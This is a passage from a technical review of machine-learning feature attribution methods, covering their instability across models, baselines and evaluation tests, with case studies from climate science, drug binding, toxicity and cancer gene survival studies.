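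The proof is correct, and Caraker and colleagues also verified it with Lean, a program that checks proofs. But the conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. If two models $f$ and $f'$ rank a pair of features differently, faithfulness to $f$ requires $j \succ k$ and faithfulness to $f'$ requires $k \succ j$, so no single ranking can be faithful to both. This holds without assuming completeness. A tie is unfaithful to both models under the definition above. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging over models and reporting ties, but this works only if "faithful" is weakened to mean that the ranking never puts the lower-scoring feature first.

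Correlation doesn't appear in the proof either. It matters only for the assumption that models with opposite rankings exist, and that assumption connects the theorem to real data. Caraker and colleagues argue from symmetry that if swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and the training procedure treats both alike, each order has a probability of one half. This is why they call the ranking a coin flip.

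That argument applies to interchangeable features, which are rarer than correlated ones. Their example is a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which they say typically have a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. These are different quantities, and one may predict default better in nearly every model. The symmetry also holds only on average over possible datasets. In any one dataset, chance makes one of two equivalent features slightly more useful, and retraining on the same data may favour that feature every time.

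For one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, the order changed in 48% of comparisons between models. In simulated data, pairs within a correlated group changed order in 16% of comparisons at a correlation of 0.5 and 19% at 0.9. Both rates are well below the 50% expected if the order were random, and the strength of the correlation had little effect.

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68%. They consider this a lower bound because the survey had only 32% power at its 10% threshold and so probably missed many cases. The paper's introduction describes the 68% as datasets where the most important feature changes, while its abstract mentions only "attribution instability". The survey result shows that instability is common, but not how many features change places in each dataset, so a researcher can't infer that a published top ten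 has a 68% chance of being wrong.

### Changing the type of model

Scientists often try several types of model and explain the most accurate one. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* tested how much the explanation depends on the type of model, using 24 datasets, four tree-based models and logistic regression. It compared SHAP scores only for cases that all five models put in the same class, which were 68% of the test cases. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

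A smaller comparison included neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |

The paper's explanation is that a linear model can't represent interactions, so its SHAP score for education depends only on education, while a tree-based model can give education a higher score when the person also has long experience. On American census data, boosted trees and logistic regression differed in at least one of the top three features for 199 of 200 people whom they classified identically. The top features were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for the trees, and years of education, sex and age for the logistic regression,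 so an auditor looking for sex discrimination would be alarmed only by the logistic regression.

Part of the gap may have other causes. Logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy, against 82.7% for the boosting library XGBoost, and two models can put a person in the same class with quite different probabilities. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees but KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, which adds sampling noise and may fill in absent features differently. When the study repeated the test with LIME on five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of comparison shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

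The paper relies most on an experiment that trained XGBoost twice on the same data with different seeds. The two models' explanations matched perfectly, with a rank correlation of 1.000, while the correlation between XGBoost's and logistic regression's explanations averaged 0.37. The paper concludes that training randomness explains none of the disagreement. But *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* points out that boosted trees come out the same every time unless the user turns on random sampling of rows or columns. If the two XGBoost models were identical, as the perfect match suggests, the experiment couldn't measure the effect of training randomness. The neural networks, which start from random weights, disagreed with each other in a third of comparisons.

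### Retraining with other settings

Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients has a single best solution for given data and a given penalty strength, so changing the seed does not change the coefficients. In practice, analysts also search for the best penalty strength, and the search can end at a different value each time. This matters when features are correlated, because a strong penalty spreads the weight evenly among them, while under a weak one the split depends on small chance variations in the data.

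An earlier version of *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* studied retraining with EvoXplain, a procedure that trains a model many times, computes an attribution for each trained model, and looks for clusters among the attributions. On a breast cancer benchmark and on COMPAS, models with similar accuracy fell into several clusters of explanations. In a test on artificial data, the explanations formed one cluster when the penalty was fixed and several when it was allowed to vary.

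If half the models give two features the scores (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which describes none of them. EvoXplain found this pattern in random forests trained on the breast cancer data: the average explanation fell outside the areas where the models' explanations were concentrated. It is less certain how separate the clusters are. The later version, which applies the procedure to cancer gene data, finds that explanations change gradually as the penalty weakens, and notes that a clustering algorithm will divide even a continuous path into clusters.

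### Can a model be stable in itself?

A hospital could prefer models whose explanations change less when they are retrained. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in an ICML position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, that which models these are depends on the attribution method. They took three image networks already trained on ordinary photographs and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. They kept the networks' inner layers frozen for ten rounds of training, then let those layers change too.

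One study compared heat maps from rounds 8 and 19 of training for the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. Both rounds belong to the same course of training, and the networks improved between them, so the comparison isn't the same as retraining from a new seed. The study used two methods related to Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each cell of a pattern map separately, while Grad-CAM++ gives each whole map one weight.

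| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM when stability is measured by overlap (the Jaccard index of the highlighted areas), and DenseNet201 is second. The two swap places under Grad-CAM++, while ResNet50V2 is last under both methods. Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 where explanations matter, because its overlap hardly depends on the method.

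The paper's own correlations undermine its recommendation of DenseNet201. When stability is measured by the correlation between the two maps, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both methods. The choice of measure therefore changes the ranking of the networks more than the choice of method does, which supports the paper's general claim. One possible reason is that overlap rewards maps that highlight nearly everything. Every cell above 20% of the maximum counted as highlighted, and two random areas that each cover 87% of an image would have an expected overlap of about 0.77. The significance tests also compare images, so they can't show whether another DenseNet201 trained from a new seed would do as well.

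### Which source of variation is larger?

Hwang and colleagues used separate seeds for training the model and running SHAP, so the effects of the two can be compared directly. Retraining usually changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the smaller datasets, Diabetes and German Credit (fewer than 1,000 people each), while rerunning SHAP changed them more on the larger ones, ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit (about 45,000 each).

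One would expect this pattern if more data makes the retrained models more alike while the number of background rows stays at 100. SHAP's noise could then become the larger part of the instability without increasing. Four datasets can't establish a general rule, particularly since they also differ in subject and in how common the predicted outcome is. Some models didn't follow the pattern, and on German Credit the seed did not control how SHAP sampled the combinations of features.

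With 45,000 borrowers, an analyst can greatly reduce the disagreement by using more background rows. In a medical study with 300 patients and few features, the analyst can use every patient as background, which removes SHAP's randomness altogether, as it did on Diabetes. The ranking may still change when the model is retrained, and more computation on explaining the first model won't reveal that.

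## Can a test show which of two conflicting attributions is right?

When two attributions conflict, researchers can test both against the model. Sarpong and Commey point out that nobody has a list of true scores to compare them with, so researchers instead test for something that true scores should predict. Every such test, or "metric", depends on an assumption about what a score means.

### Deleting and inserting features

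The most common test is deletion, also called pixel flipping, which several of the studies above used. The software replaces the features with a placeholder value one after another, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and records the model's output after each step. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes the usual summary, the area under the resulting curve. For $d$ features, this is essentially the average output

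$$A = \frac{1}{d+1} \sum_{s=0}^{d} f\big(x^{(s)}\big)$$

where $x^{(s)}$ is the input with its $s$ top-ranked features replaced. A smaller area is better, because removing the important features should lower the output early. The insertion test starts from an empty input and adds features in order of importance, so the output should rise early. Another version deletes the least important features first, and the output should then stay high for as long as possible.

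These tests assume that the output falls because the model has lost information. It can also fall because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, ran the deletion test on Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. Integrated Gradients lowered the output fastest at first, but its curve levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, in which small, well-placed changes mislead a network. The steep early drop may therefore show which pixels disrupt the network most easily rather than those it normally relies on.

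Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, list this as a way to get a good score without a better explanation. They also describe the opposite error. If two features carry the same information, the output may stay high after one is removed, so a correct attribution gets a bad score.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the replacement itself disturbs a network. They removed random regions from photographs, filled the gaps in different ways, and recorded the probability the network still gave to the original class. The probability stayed highest when a diffusion model, a type of image generator, filled the gaps. It fell fastest when the gaps were filled with pieces of other training photographs, because these are realistic in themselves but do not match the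 rest of the picture.

How strange an input looks to a person doesn't reliably predict how it will affect a network. Two ResNet-50 networks responded very differently when plain patches of the average colour covered parts of an image. The one trained partly on heavily altered images still recognised the object when much of it was covered.

Blücher and colleagues then varied the deletion test, using five kinds of replacement, four region sizes and two networks. The resulting 40 versions ranked the same attribution methods in 17 different orders when the most important regions were deleted first, and in 23 when the least important were deleted first. The table shows an example with three methods.

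| Replacement | Deleted first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of training photographs | Most important | Integrated Gradients | Relevance propagation | Gradient |
| Pieces of training photographs | Least important | Relevance propagation | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most important | Relevance propagation | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least important | Integrated Gradients | Relevance propagation | Gradient |

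Integrated Gradients comes first in two versions of the test and last in the other two. As a remedy, Blücher and colleagues take the area under the curve when the least important regions are deleted first and subtract the area when the most important are deleted first. A replacement that disturbs the network lowers both areas, so much of its effect cancels. This reduced the number of different rankings to seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking. The combined measure is more consistent, but it could still be biased towards certain methods.

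### Why a deletion test favours methods like itself

For the earlier linear model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 5), Integrated Gradients gives (2, 5) with baseline (0, 0) and (2, 1) with baseline (0, 4). The test deletes $x_2$ first under the first attribution and $x_1$ first under the second. The table gives the area for each deletion order with each baseline as the replacement.

| Baseline of the attribution | Area, replacing with (0, 0) | Area, replacing with (0, 4) |
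|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (7 + 2 + 0)/3 = 3.00 | (7 + 6 + 4)/3 = 5.67 |
| (0, 4) | (7 + 5 + 0)/3 = 4.00 | (7 + 5 + 4)/3 = 5.33 |

Each attribution scores best on the test that uses its own baseline. This happens in every linear model, including the one in the loan experiment of Chen and colleagues, because replacing a feature with its baseline value changes the output by exactly the feature's score. The area under the curve is smallest when the largest drops come first, so no ranking can produce a smaller area than the one whose baseline matches the test's replacement values. A researcher therefore can't use this test to choose a baseline, because the choice of replacement values already determines which baseline scores best.

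In models with interactions, attributions often score better when the test replaces hidden features the same way the attribution method did, though this is not guaranteed. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with four kinds of replacement and tested each version with all four. On the combined measure, the version that matched the test scored highest in three tests and came second by 0.0015 in the other. They find it reassuring that even the worst mismatch scored 0.40, above the 0.35 of relevance propagation, the best of the methods that score single pixels. However, the Shapley values and the test both hid the same 25 regions of each image, which may have given the Shapley values an advantage whatever filled the regions.

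A much larger benchmark by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, supports this suspicion. It ranked 17 methods with 20 tests. On images, occlusion came third in a test that removes whole regions and 16th in one that removes pixels in small steps. The researchers attribute this difference to the fact that occlusion and the first test both cover large areas with a fixed value. KernelSHAP came between 8th and 17th on the 11 tests of faithfulness, although Shapley values had come first in the study by Blücher and colleagues.

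*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that a brute-force search could find the deletion order that gives the best possible result. That order would itself be a valid explanation, closely related to occlusion. A deletion test therefore measures how close a method comes to one particular kind of explanation, so it cannot compare different kinds neutrally.

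### Retraining the model and randomising its weights

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced ROAR (Remove and Retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). For each attribution method, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with an average value. They then trained a new network on the altered training images, so that the altered test images would not be unfamiliar to it, and measured its accuracy. If the method has found the pixels the network needs, accuracy should drop sharply. Removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients or Integrated Gradients reduced accuracy no more than removing pixels at random.

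The drawback is that ROAR tests a new network instead of the one that the attribution explained. Suppose a model uses $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, an exact copy of $x_1$. An attribution that gives all the credit to $x_1$ is right about this model. But after $x_1$ is removed, the new model learns to use $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so ROAR counts $x_1$ as unimportant. The *User guidelines* of Quantus, a software library for testing explanations, use a similar case to distinguish tests that are true to the data from tests that are true to the model. ROAR mainly measures whether the data still contain the information needed for the prediction.

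The shape of the removed region can also reveal the image's class to a retrained network. If a method picks out exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognise. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leak strongly affects the results. Their test, ROAD, fills the holes to make them harder to detect. It needs no retraining and reduces computation by up to 99%.

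In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the attribution map each time. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network has learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same maps after the upper layers were randomized.

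This check can expose a bad method, but passing it is only weak evidence that a method is good. A procedure that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because new weights would give new noise. Binder and colleagues made this point in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023) and also showed that strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay strong when only the upper layers are random, so even a faithful map should keep part of its pattern. The check also can't settle most conflicts between reputable methods. For $x_1 x_2^2$ at (3, 1), the gradient (1, 6) and the Shapley value (1.5, 1.5) both change when the model does, so both pass.

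### Models with known answers

A researcher can also build a case where the right answer is known in advance. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-drawn birds whose parts can be removed without leaving a patch in the picture. It compares the attribution given to each part with the change in the network's output when that part is missing. This largely solves the problem of strange inputs, but the "known answer" is again the effect of a removal, so the test suits methods that measure that effect.

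Other benchmarks determine the correct attribution from how the data were generated. CLEVR-XAI, for example, checks whether the highest attribution scores fall on the objects relevant to a question about a scene. This assumes that the network learned to use those objects. If it relied on a shortcut in the background instead, the benchmark would mark a faithful attribution as wrong. The same can happen when a model uses a suppressor variable, which improves its predictions but carries no information about the outcome by itself.

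With a linear model, the researcher knows exactly what the model computes but still has to choose between the two standards described earlier, the coefficient alone or the coefficient times the feature's value. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) treats the coefficient times the value as the correct attribution. Plain gradients, which equal the coefficients in a linear model, would then be wrong by definition.

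### Do the tests agree with each other?

Barr and colleagues used their linear model to check three tests of explanation quality. They started with the true scores and assigned a growing share of them to the wrong cases, so that the explanations became steadily worse. Only ablation, which perturbs features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance, gave steadily worse results as the explanations worsened. The other two tests were the prediction gap, which adds a little noise to the top-k features and records the change in output, and the bottleneck distance, which compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with the shapes of sets from other methods.

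The prediction gap also depends heavily on $k$. Barr and colleagues compared baselines for Integrated Gradients on a spam email dataset with 57 features. Emails of the opposite class were the best baseline for $k$ up to 11, a sample of training emails for $k$ from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature for larger $k$. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that someone could manipulate a test's result by changing such settings in ways that look innocent.

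Barr and colleagues conclude that there is little consensus on faithfulness, but their lists of the three best explanations show more agreement than this suggests. Ablation and the prediction gap gave the same top three, in the same order, on all five datasets. The bottleneck distance shared only four of those 15 selections. Most of the disagreement about the top three therefore comes from the bottleneck distance, which, as they acknowledge, measures similarity to other explanations and not faithfulness.

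Klein and colleagues ran a far larger study on photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes. It covered 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, method and test, and produced about 327,000 attribution maps. Eleven of the 20 tests measure faithfulness, six measure stability under small input changes and three measure how simple the map is. For each method, they checked whether tests of the same property gave ranks closer together than random ranks. On images, this was true in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, Gradient times Input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM.

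For KernelSHAP and two other relatives of SHAP, the tests agreed in a large majority of cases, though KernelSHAP mostly ranked poorly for faithfulness on images. One method based on attention weights came first on three tests of faithfulness and last on another, sufficiency, which checks whether images with similar maps share a predicted class. Klein and colleagues note that sufficiency hardly works on ImageNet, because a sample of 100 images from 1,000 classes rarely contains enough images of any one class. Some of the disagreement between tests therefore comes from using tests that do not suit the data.

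Improved tests did not make the rankings of attribution methods agree. ROAD was designed to correct the problem of unfamiliar inputs in deletion tests, but its rankings correlated negatively with those from the deletion tests. This could be because unfamiliar inputs cause a large error, or because ROAD introduces an error of its own.

Klein and colleagues reran three methods from the benchmark on ImageNet, each with three realistic combinations of settings. The methods were Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Most test scores did not change significantly, which seems at first to contradict the evidence that settings matter. The main exception was the noise level in Expected Gradients, which affected the scores for stability and simplicity.

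This experiment measured changes in the test scores rather than in the maps, so it could miss the changes in individual maps that Bansal and colleagues observed. It also left out LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, whose segments and patch sizes had large effects in other studies. The result supports the benchmark's ranking of the three methods it tested, but it doesn't show that a scientist can ignore their settings.

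Some conflicts between tests are unavoidable because the tests measure different qualities. A map that gives every pixel a score of zero is perfectly stable and simple, but useless. If a model's behaviour changes abruptly between two similar inputs, a faithful attribution must change too, so it scores badly on stability. *Towards Quantifying Incompatibilities in Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions* (Decker and Tresp, 2026) introduces an index of how strongly two criteria conflict for a given input, and a way to find where in the attribution the trade-off is concentrated. Decker and Tresp also note that different versions of the same criterion can give inconsistent conclusions.

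Another flaw, which is easier to fix, is that stability tests can compare attributions for two images with different predicted classes. A changed attribution is not a sign of instability in such pairs. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) found that up to 99% of image pairs had different predicted classes in some conditions, so it compares only pairs with the same prediction.

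### Is agreement among methods evidence?

Without a reliable test, a researcher may prefer the attribution that most methods support. The researcher can formalise this idea by using the bottleneck distance to select the explanation closest to all the others. Barr and colleagues point out that this approach will probably select a poor explanation if most of the candidates are poor.

The earlier example of a patient with a blood sugar level of zero shows how this can happen. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value, all with a zero baseline, give that level a score of zero, and so does Gradient times Input. The agreement of these four methods adds no evidence, because each score is zero for the same reason. Klein and colleagues found a similar dependence in practice. Integrated Gradients, Gradient times Input and DeepLIFT rose and fell together in the rankings, so agreement among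 the three provides little more evidence than one of them alone.

Agreement is more informative when the methods differ in an assumption that could have changed the result. If blood sugar ranked first whether the baseline was zero, a healthy average or a sample of real patients, the finding would not depend on the choice among these baselines. It could still depend on something all three analyses share, such as the trained model.

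### Testing for one stated question

The tests can't show which attribution is right in general, but they can show which method answers a particular question. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that methods with different goals should not always be compared on the same test. For instance, gradients were not designed to add up to the model's output, so it is not a defect that they don't.

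Suppose a model computes $\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.1x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), where either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone is enough to keep the maximum at 1. With a zero baseline, occlusion gives (0, 0, 0.1) and the Shapley value gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.1). Occlusion is right to rank $x_3$ first if the test is which single feature lowers the output most when set to zero. If the test is instead which pair lowers it most, the Shapley value, unlike occlusion, ranks the right two features highest, because setting $x_1$ and $x_2$ to zero lowers the output by 1 and setting any other pair to zero lowers it by only 0.1.

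Here the test can legitimately use the same replacement value as the method, because the question determines that value. A hydrologist who wants to know whether a network would still find a river if part of the river were dry land should fill that part with land in both the attribution and the test. Gipiškis and Kurasova similarly recommend that authors state which test takes priority when two conflict, and why. They would give deletion priority over insertion in a safety audit that looks for the features a model needs.

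For a model with three features, the analyst can answer such questions directly and needs no attribution. With 1,000 genes there are 499,500 pairs, so a ranking is a useful shortcut for finding the pair with the largest effect. The analyst can check the ranking by setting a random sample of pairs to the chosen values and seeing whether any change the output more than the top-ranked pairs.

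## What happens to scientific findings when the attribution method changes?

Unstable attributions harm science when they change what researchers report, such as which stretch of ocean, genes or atoms they identify as important. The climate and drug-binding studies below mostly keep the model fixed and change only the explanation. The studies of genes, heartbeats and gut bacteria also retrain the model, which is closer to a second laboratory repeating the analysis.

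### Climate: which regions does a network rely on?

Greenhouse gases warm the whole planet, but one year's temperature map also contains chance variation such as El Niño. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) asked which regions help a neural network distinguish the warming from this variation. They used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100, which have the same greenhouse gases but differ in their chance variation. They trained a small network to predict a year's global temperature, averaged over all the simulations, from one simulation's map of that year. On test data, it was off by 0.068°C on average.

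Mamalakis and colleagues then used four baselines to explain one prediction, 15.4°C for the simulated year 2022. The Integrated Gradients scores add up to a different total for each baseline, so each baseline corresponds to a different question about the prediction.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Sum of the scores | Question | Regions with the strongest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Why is the Earth not at 0°C? | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
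| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Why is 2022 warmer than the 19th century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Why is 2022 cooler than 2025? | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Why is 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

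The Himalayas stand out when the baseline is the 19th century or the late 21st, but not when it is zero. These maps do not contradict each other. Heat in the tropics explains why the Earth is not at 0°C, but it hardly distinguishes 2022 from 1850. A paper could mislead readers by presenting one map as "the regions that matter" without naming the baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues noted that geoscientists typically did not discuss the baseline.

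The findings for each baseline held when the researchers switched methods. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, gave almost the same maps as Integrated Gradients. The researchers think this is because the network is simple and the task nearly linear. In an exactly linear model, the two methods must agree if they use the same baseline. Their agreement here is good evidence about this network but weak evidence that they would agree on deeper ones.

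Even these stable maps are easy to misread. The high latitudes warm strongly in the simulations, yet both methods gave them low scores. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much by chance to indicate global warming reliably. If so, the maps show where the network can detect warming most easily rather than where it is strongest.

Methods can also conflict when they share a baseline. In 2021, Labe and Barnes trained a network to recognise the decade of a simulated temperature map. They used layer-wise relevance propagation and identified the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia as key regions. The North Atlantic stands out because a patch of it cools while most of the planet warms. In *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues repeated the task with 40 simulations of the years 1920 to 2080 and explained the network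 with nine methods.

DeepSHAP and the z-rule, a version of relevance propagation, gave parts of the North Atlantic scores of opposite sign for the year 2068, as different patch contents did in the flood experiment. Both methods compared the map with the average climate, so the baseline can't explain the conflict. Bommer and colleagues attribute it to the formulas. The z-rule is equivalent to Gradient times Input, while DeepSHAP estimates the effect of removing features. The two methods agreed on Australia and the Antarctic.

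To choose a method, Bommer and colleagues scored all nine on five properties. They rescaled each score so that a random map gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, like the chance correction for top-k lists. Every method did well on stability under small input changes (0.85 to 0.93), so that property did not help them choose. The z-rule, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients were the most faithful, with scores of up to 0.6. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad were less faithful but responded more to randomisation of the network's weights. The researchers chose the z-rule and concluded from its map that the network depends heavily on the North Atlantic.

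The North Atlantic finding survived, but the check was not very independent, because the chosen method belongs to the family that produced the finding. The researchers also tested how many of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box around the North Atlantic, and no method scored above 0.33. They suspect that the box had the wrong size or position, but most of the top pixels may lie outside the North Atlantic. The findings for Australia and the Antarctic are safer, since they don't depend on which of the two methods a researcher picks.

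Neither climate study had a correct map for comparison. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) avoids this problem by using artificial data for which the researchers know the correct attributions in advance. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a physical system with known equations. The researchers trained a network to forecast Lorenz-63, a classic chaotic system of three equations that describes a simplified flow of heated fluid. The forecasts were almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9999.

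Higgs and colleagues used the equations to calculate how the real system depends on each variable. They made separate references for gradients, for methods with a built-in baseline such as Gradient times Input, and for methods with a chosen baseline such as Integrated Gradients. They found that these three families measure different things, as the different baselines did in the climate maps. They also found that the network's explanations can differ most from the physics where its forecasts are most accurate.

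A network's output can be accurate even when its slope is wrong. For example, if the output differs from the truth by $0.001 \sin(1000x)$, the error never exceeds 0.001, but the slope can be wrong by as much as 1. High accuracy alone therefore does not justify treating a network's attributions as a description of the physics.

### Drugs and toxins: which atoms matter?

Chemists want to know which atoms of a drug make it bind to a protein. In *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*, Mahindran, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained graph neural networks to predict how strongly a drug binds. These networks treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. The study used two datasets. KIBA covers drugs that act on kinases, which are enzymes that regulate signals in cells, and GLASS covers a family of receptors that about 35% of approved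 drugs target.

The researchers explained the same network with Gradient times Input, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Each method selected the highest-scoring share of a drug's atoms. Mahindran and colleagues measured overlap as the number of atoms that all four methods selected, divided by the number that at least one selected. If each method picked a share $p$ of the atoms at random, the overlap would be about

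$$\frac{p^4}{1 - (1-p)^4}$$

which is 1/15 when each method picks half.

| Share each method selects | Overlap, KIBA | Overlap, GLASS | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.0003 |
| 30% | 0.057 | 0.065 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.153 | 0.164 | 0.067 |

An overlap of 0.16 could mean that, in a drug with 30 atoms, the four methods together select 25 atoms but agree on only 4. This is more than twice the chance level, but chemists using different methods would get very different lists. The measure is also strict, because an atom counts as shared only if all four methods select it. One of the four is Guided Backpropagation, which gave nearly the same maps for a partly randomised network as for the trained one in the sanity check described earlier.

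Mahindran and colleagues then checked the shared atoms against three-dimensional structures that other scientists had determined by experiment. The structures show the drug attached to its protein in 759 kinase complexes and 161 receptor complexes. They provide outside evidence because the network was not given information about how the drugs fit into the proteins. The table gives the share of drug atoms near the protein that all four methods had selected, with distances in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre).

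| Distance from the binding pocket | KIBA | GLASS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 Å | 76% | 33% |
| Up to 3 Å | 15% | 15% |
| Up to 4 Å | 13% | 11% |

The researchers conclude that the shared atoms are chemically meaningful even though the methods disagree. In the drug bosentan, for example, all seven shared atoms touch the receptor. This comes closer to experimental confirmation than anything in the climate studies, although the researchers ran no new laboratory tests.

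The evidence is much weaker beyond 2 Å, although chemists commonly count contacts up to 4 Å. An overlap of about 0.15 means that the shared atoms make up at most about 15% of a molecule on average, so the 11 to 15% found within 3 or 4 Å is roughly what one would expect anywhere in the drug. The 76% found within 2 Å comes from a small group of atoms. At most about a sixth of the kinase drugs' atoms within 4 Å can lie within 2 Å, because the share falls from 76% to 13%.

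The shared atoms also tended to lie near the edge of the molecule, where any atom is more likely to touch the protein. Comparing them with other atoms near the edge would show whether the methods detect more than closeness to the edge. For drugs that bind to the same protein, the shared atoms did not generally cluster in one place. There is therefore some evidence that the methods identify the closest contacts, but little that they find the binding site in general.

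A study of toxicity shows why such comparisons need a control. *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI* (Hartog, Krüger and colleagues, 2024) examined which parts of a molecule a network uses to predict whether the molecule causes mutations. The network reads molecules as text, and one molecule can have several spellings. Ethanol, for instance, can be CCO or OCC. The study applied eight explanation methods to the network's predictions for different spellings of the same molecules.

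The explanations differed significantly between spellings of the same molecule, so a chemist could get a different explanation just by writing the molecule another way. The explanations of networks with random weights varied by a similar amount. Hartog and colleagues also measured how much importance the methods assigned to structural alerts, which are groups of atoms that experts associate with toxicity. The alerts received similar importance in trained networks and in networks with random weights, so a match with expert knowledge did not show that the network had learned that knowledge. The same control would show whether the drug-binding study's finding that the shared atoms lie close to the protein depends on training.

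### Cancer: which genes predict survival?

In *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026) looked for genes whose activity predicts how long cancer patients live. They used data on 6,248 patients with 15 types of cancer and gave their network 2,000 genes per patient. For each cancer, they trained 50 networks on different splits of the patients and listed the 100 highest-scoring genes under each of six attribution methods. The networks were only moderately accurate, ordering 62% of patient pairs correctly by survival in the median cancer, compared with 50% by chance.

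Zuo and colleagues used the Kuncheva index, which applies the same chance correction to the overlap, to compare the lists from different splits. Two random lists of 100 genes out of 2,000 share five on average, so an index of 0 means five shared genes and an index of 1 means all 100 are shared.

The least stable method was permutation importance, which shuffles one gene's values among the patients and measures the loss of accuracy. Its median index was about 0.02, or roughly seven shared genes. For lower-grade glioma, a brain cancer, DeepSHAP scored above 0.41, or about 44 shared genes. Even in this favourable case, more than half of the candidate genes changed when the researchers trained the model on different patients.

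Zuo and colleagues say permutation importance fails because genes work together, and shuffling one gene creates combinations that don't occur in nature. Another likely reason is that shuffling one gene among 2,000 barely changes the predicted order of survival, so the measured loss is mostly noise.

The list as a whole may be more reliable than its individual genes. In lower-grade glioma, a median of 96 of DeepSHAP's top 100 genes had a statistical link with survival when each gene was tested separately. If many correlated genes carry the same signal, two lists can share fewer than half their genes and still both consist of genes linked to survival. A claim that the network uses survival-related genes can then hold even when a claim about one particular gene does not.

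Zuo and colleagues propose using stability as a practical proxy for biological validity. Across networks, more stable gene lists contained more survival-linked genes, even after adjusting for accuracy. However, this pattern did not hold across attribution methods. Relevance propagation was far more stable than permutation importance, but its lists contained fewer survival-linked genes, with a median of about 26 across the 15 cancers, compared with about 29 for permutation importance and 37.5 for DeepSHAP.

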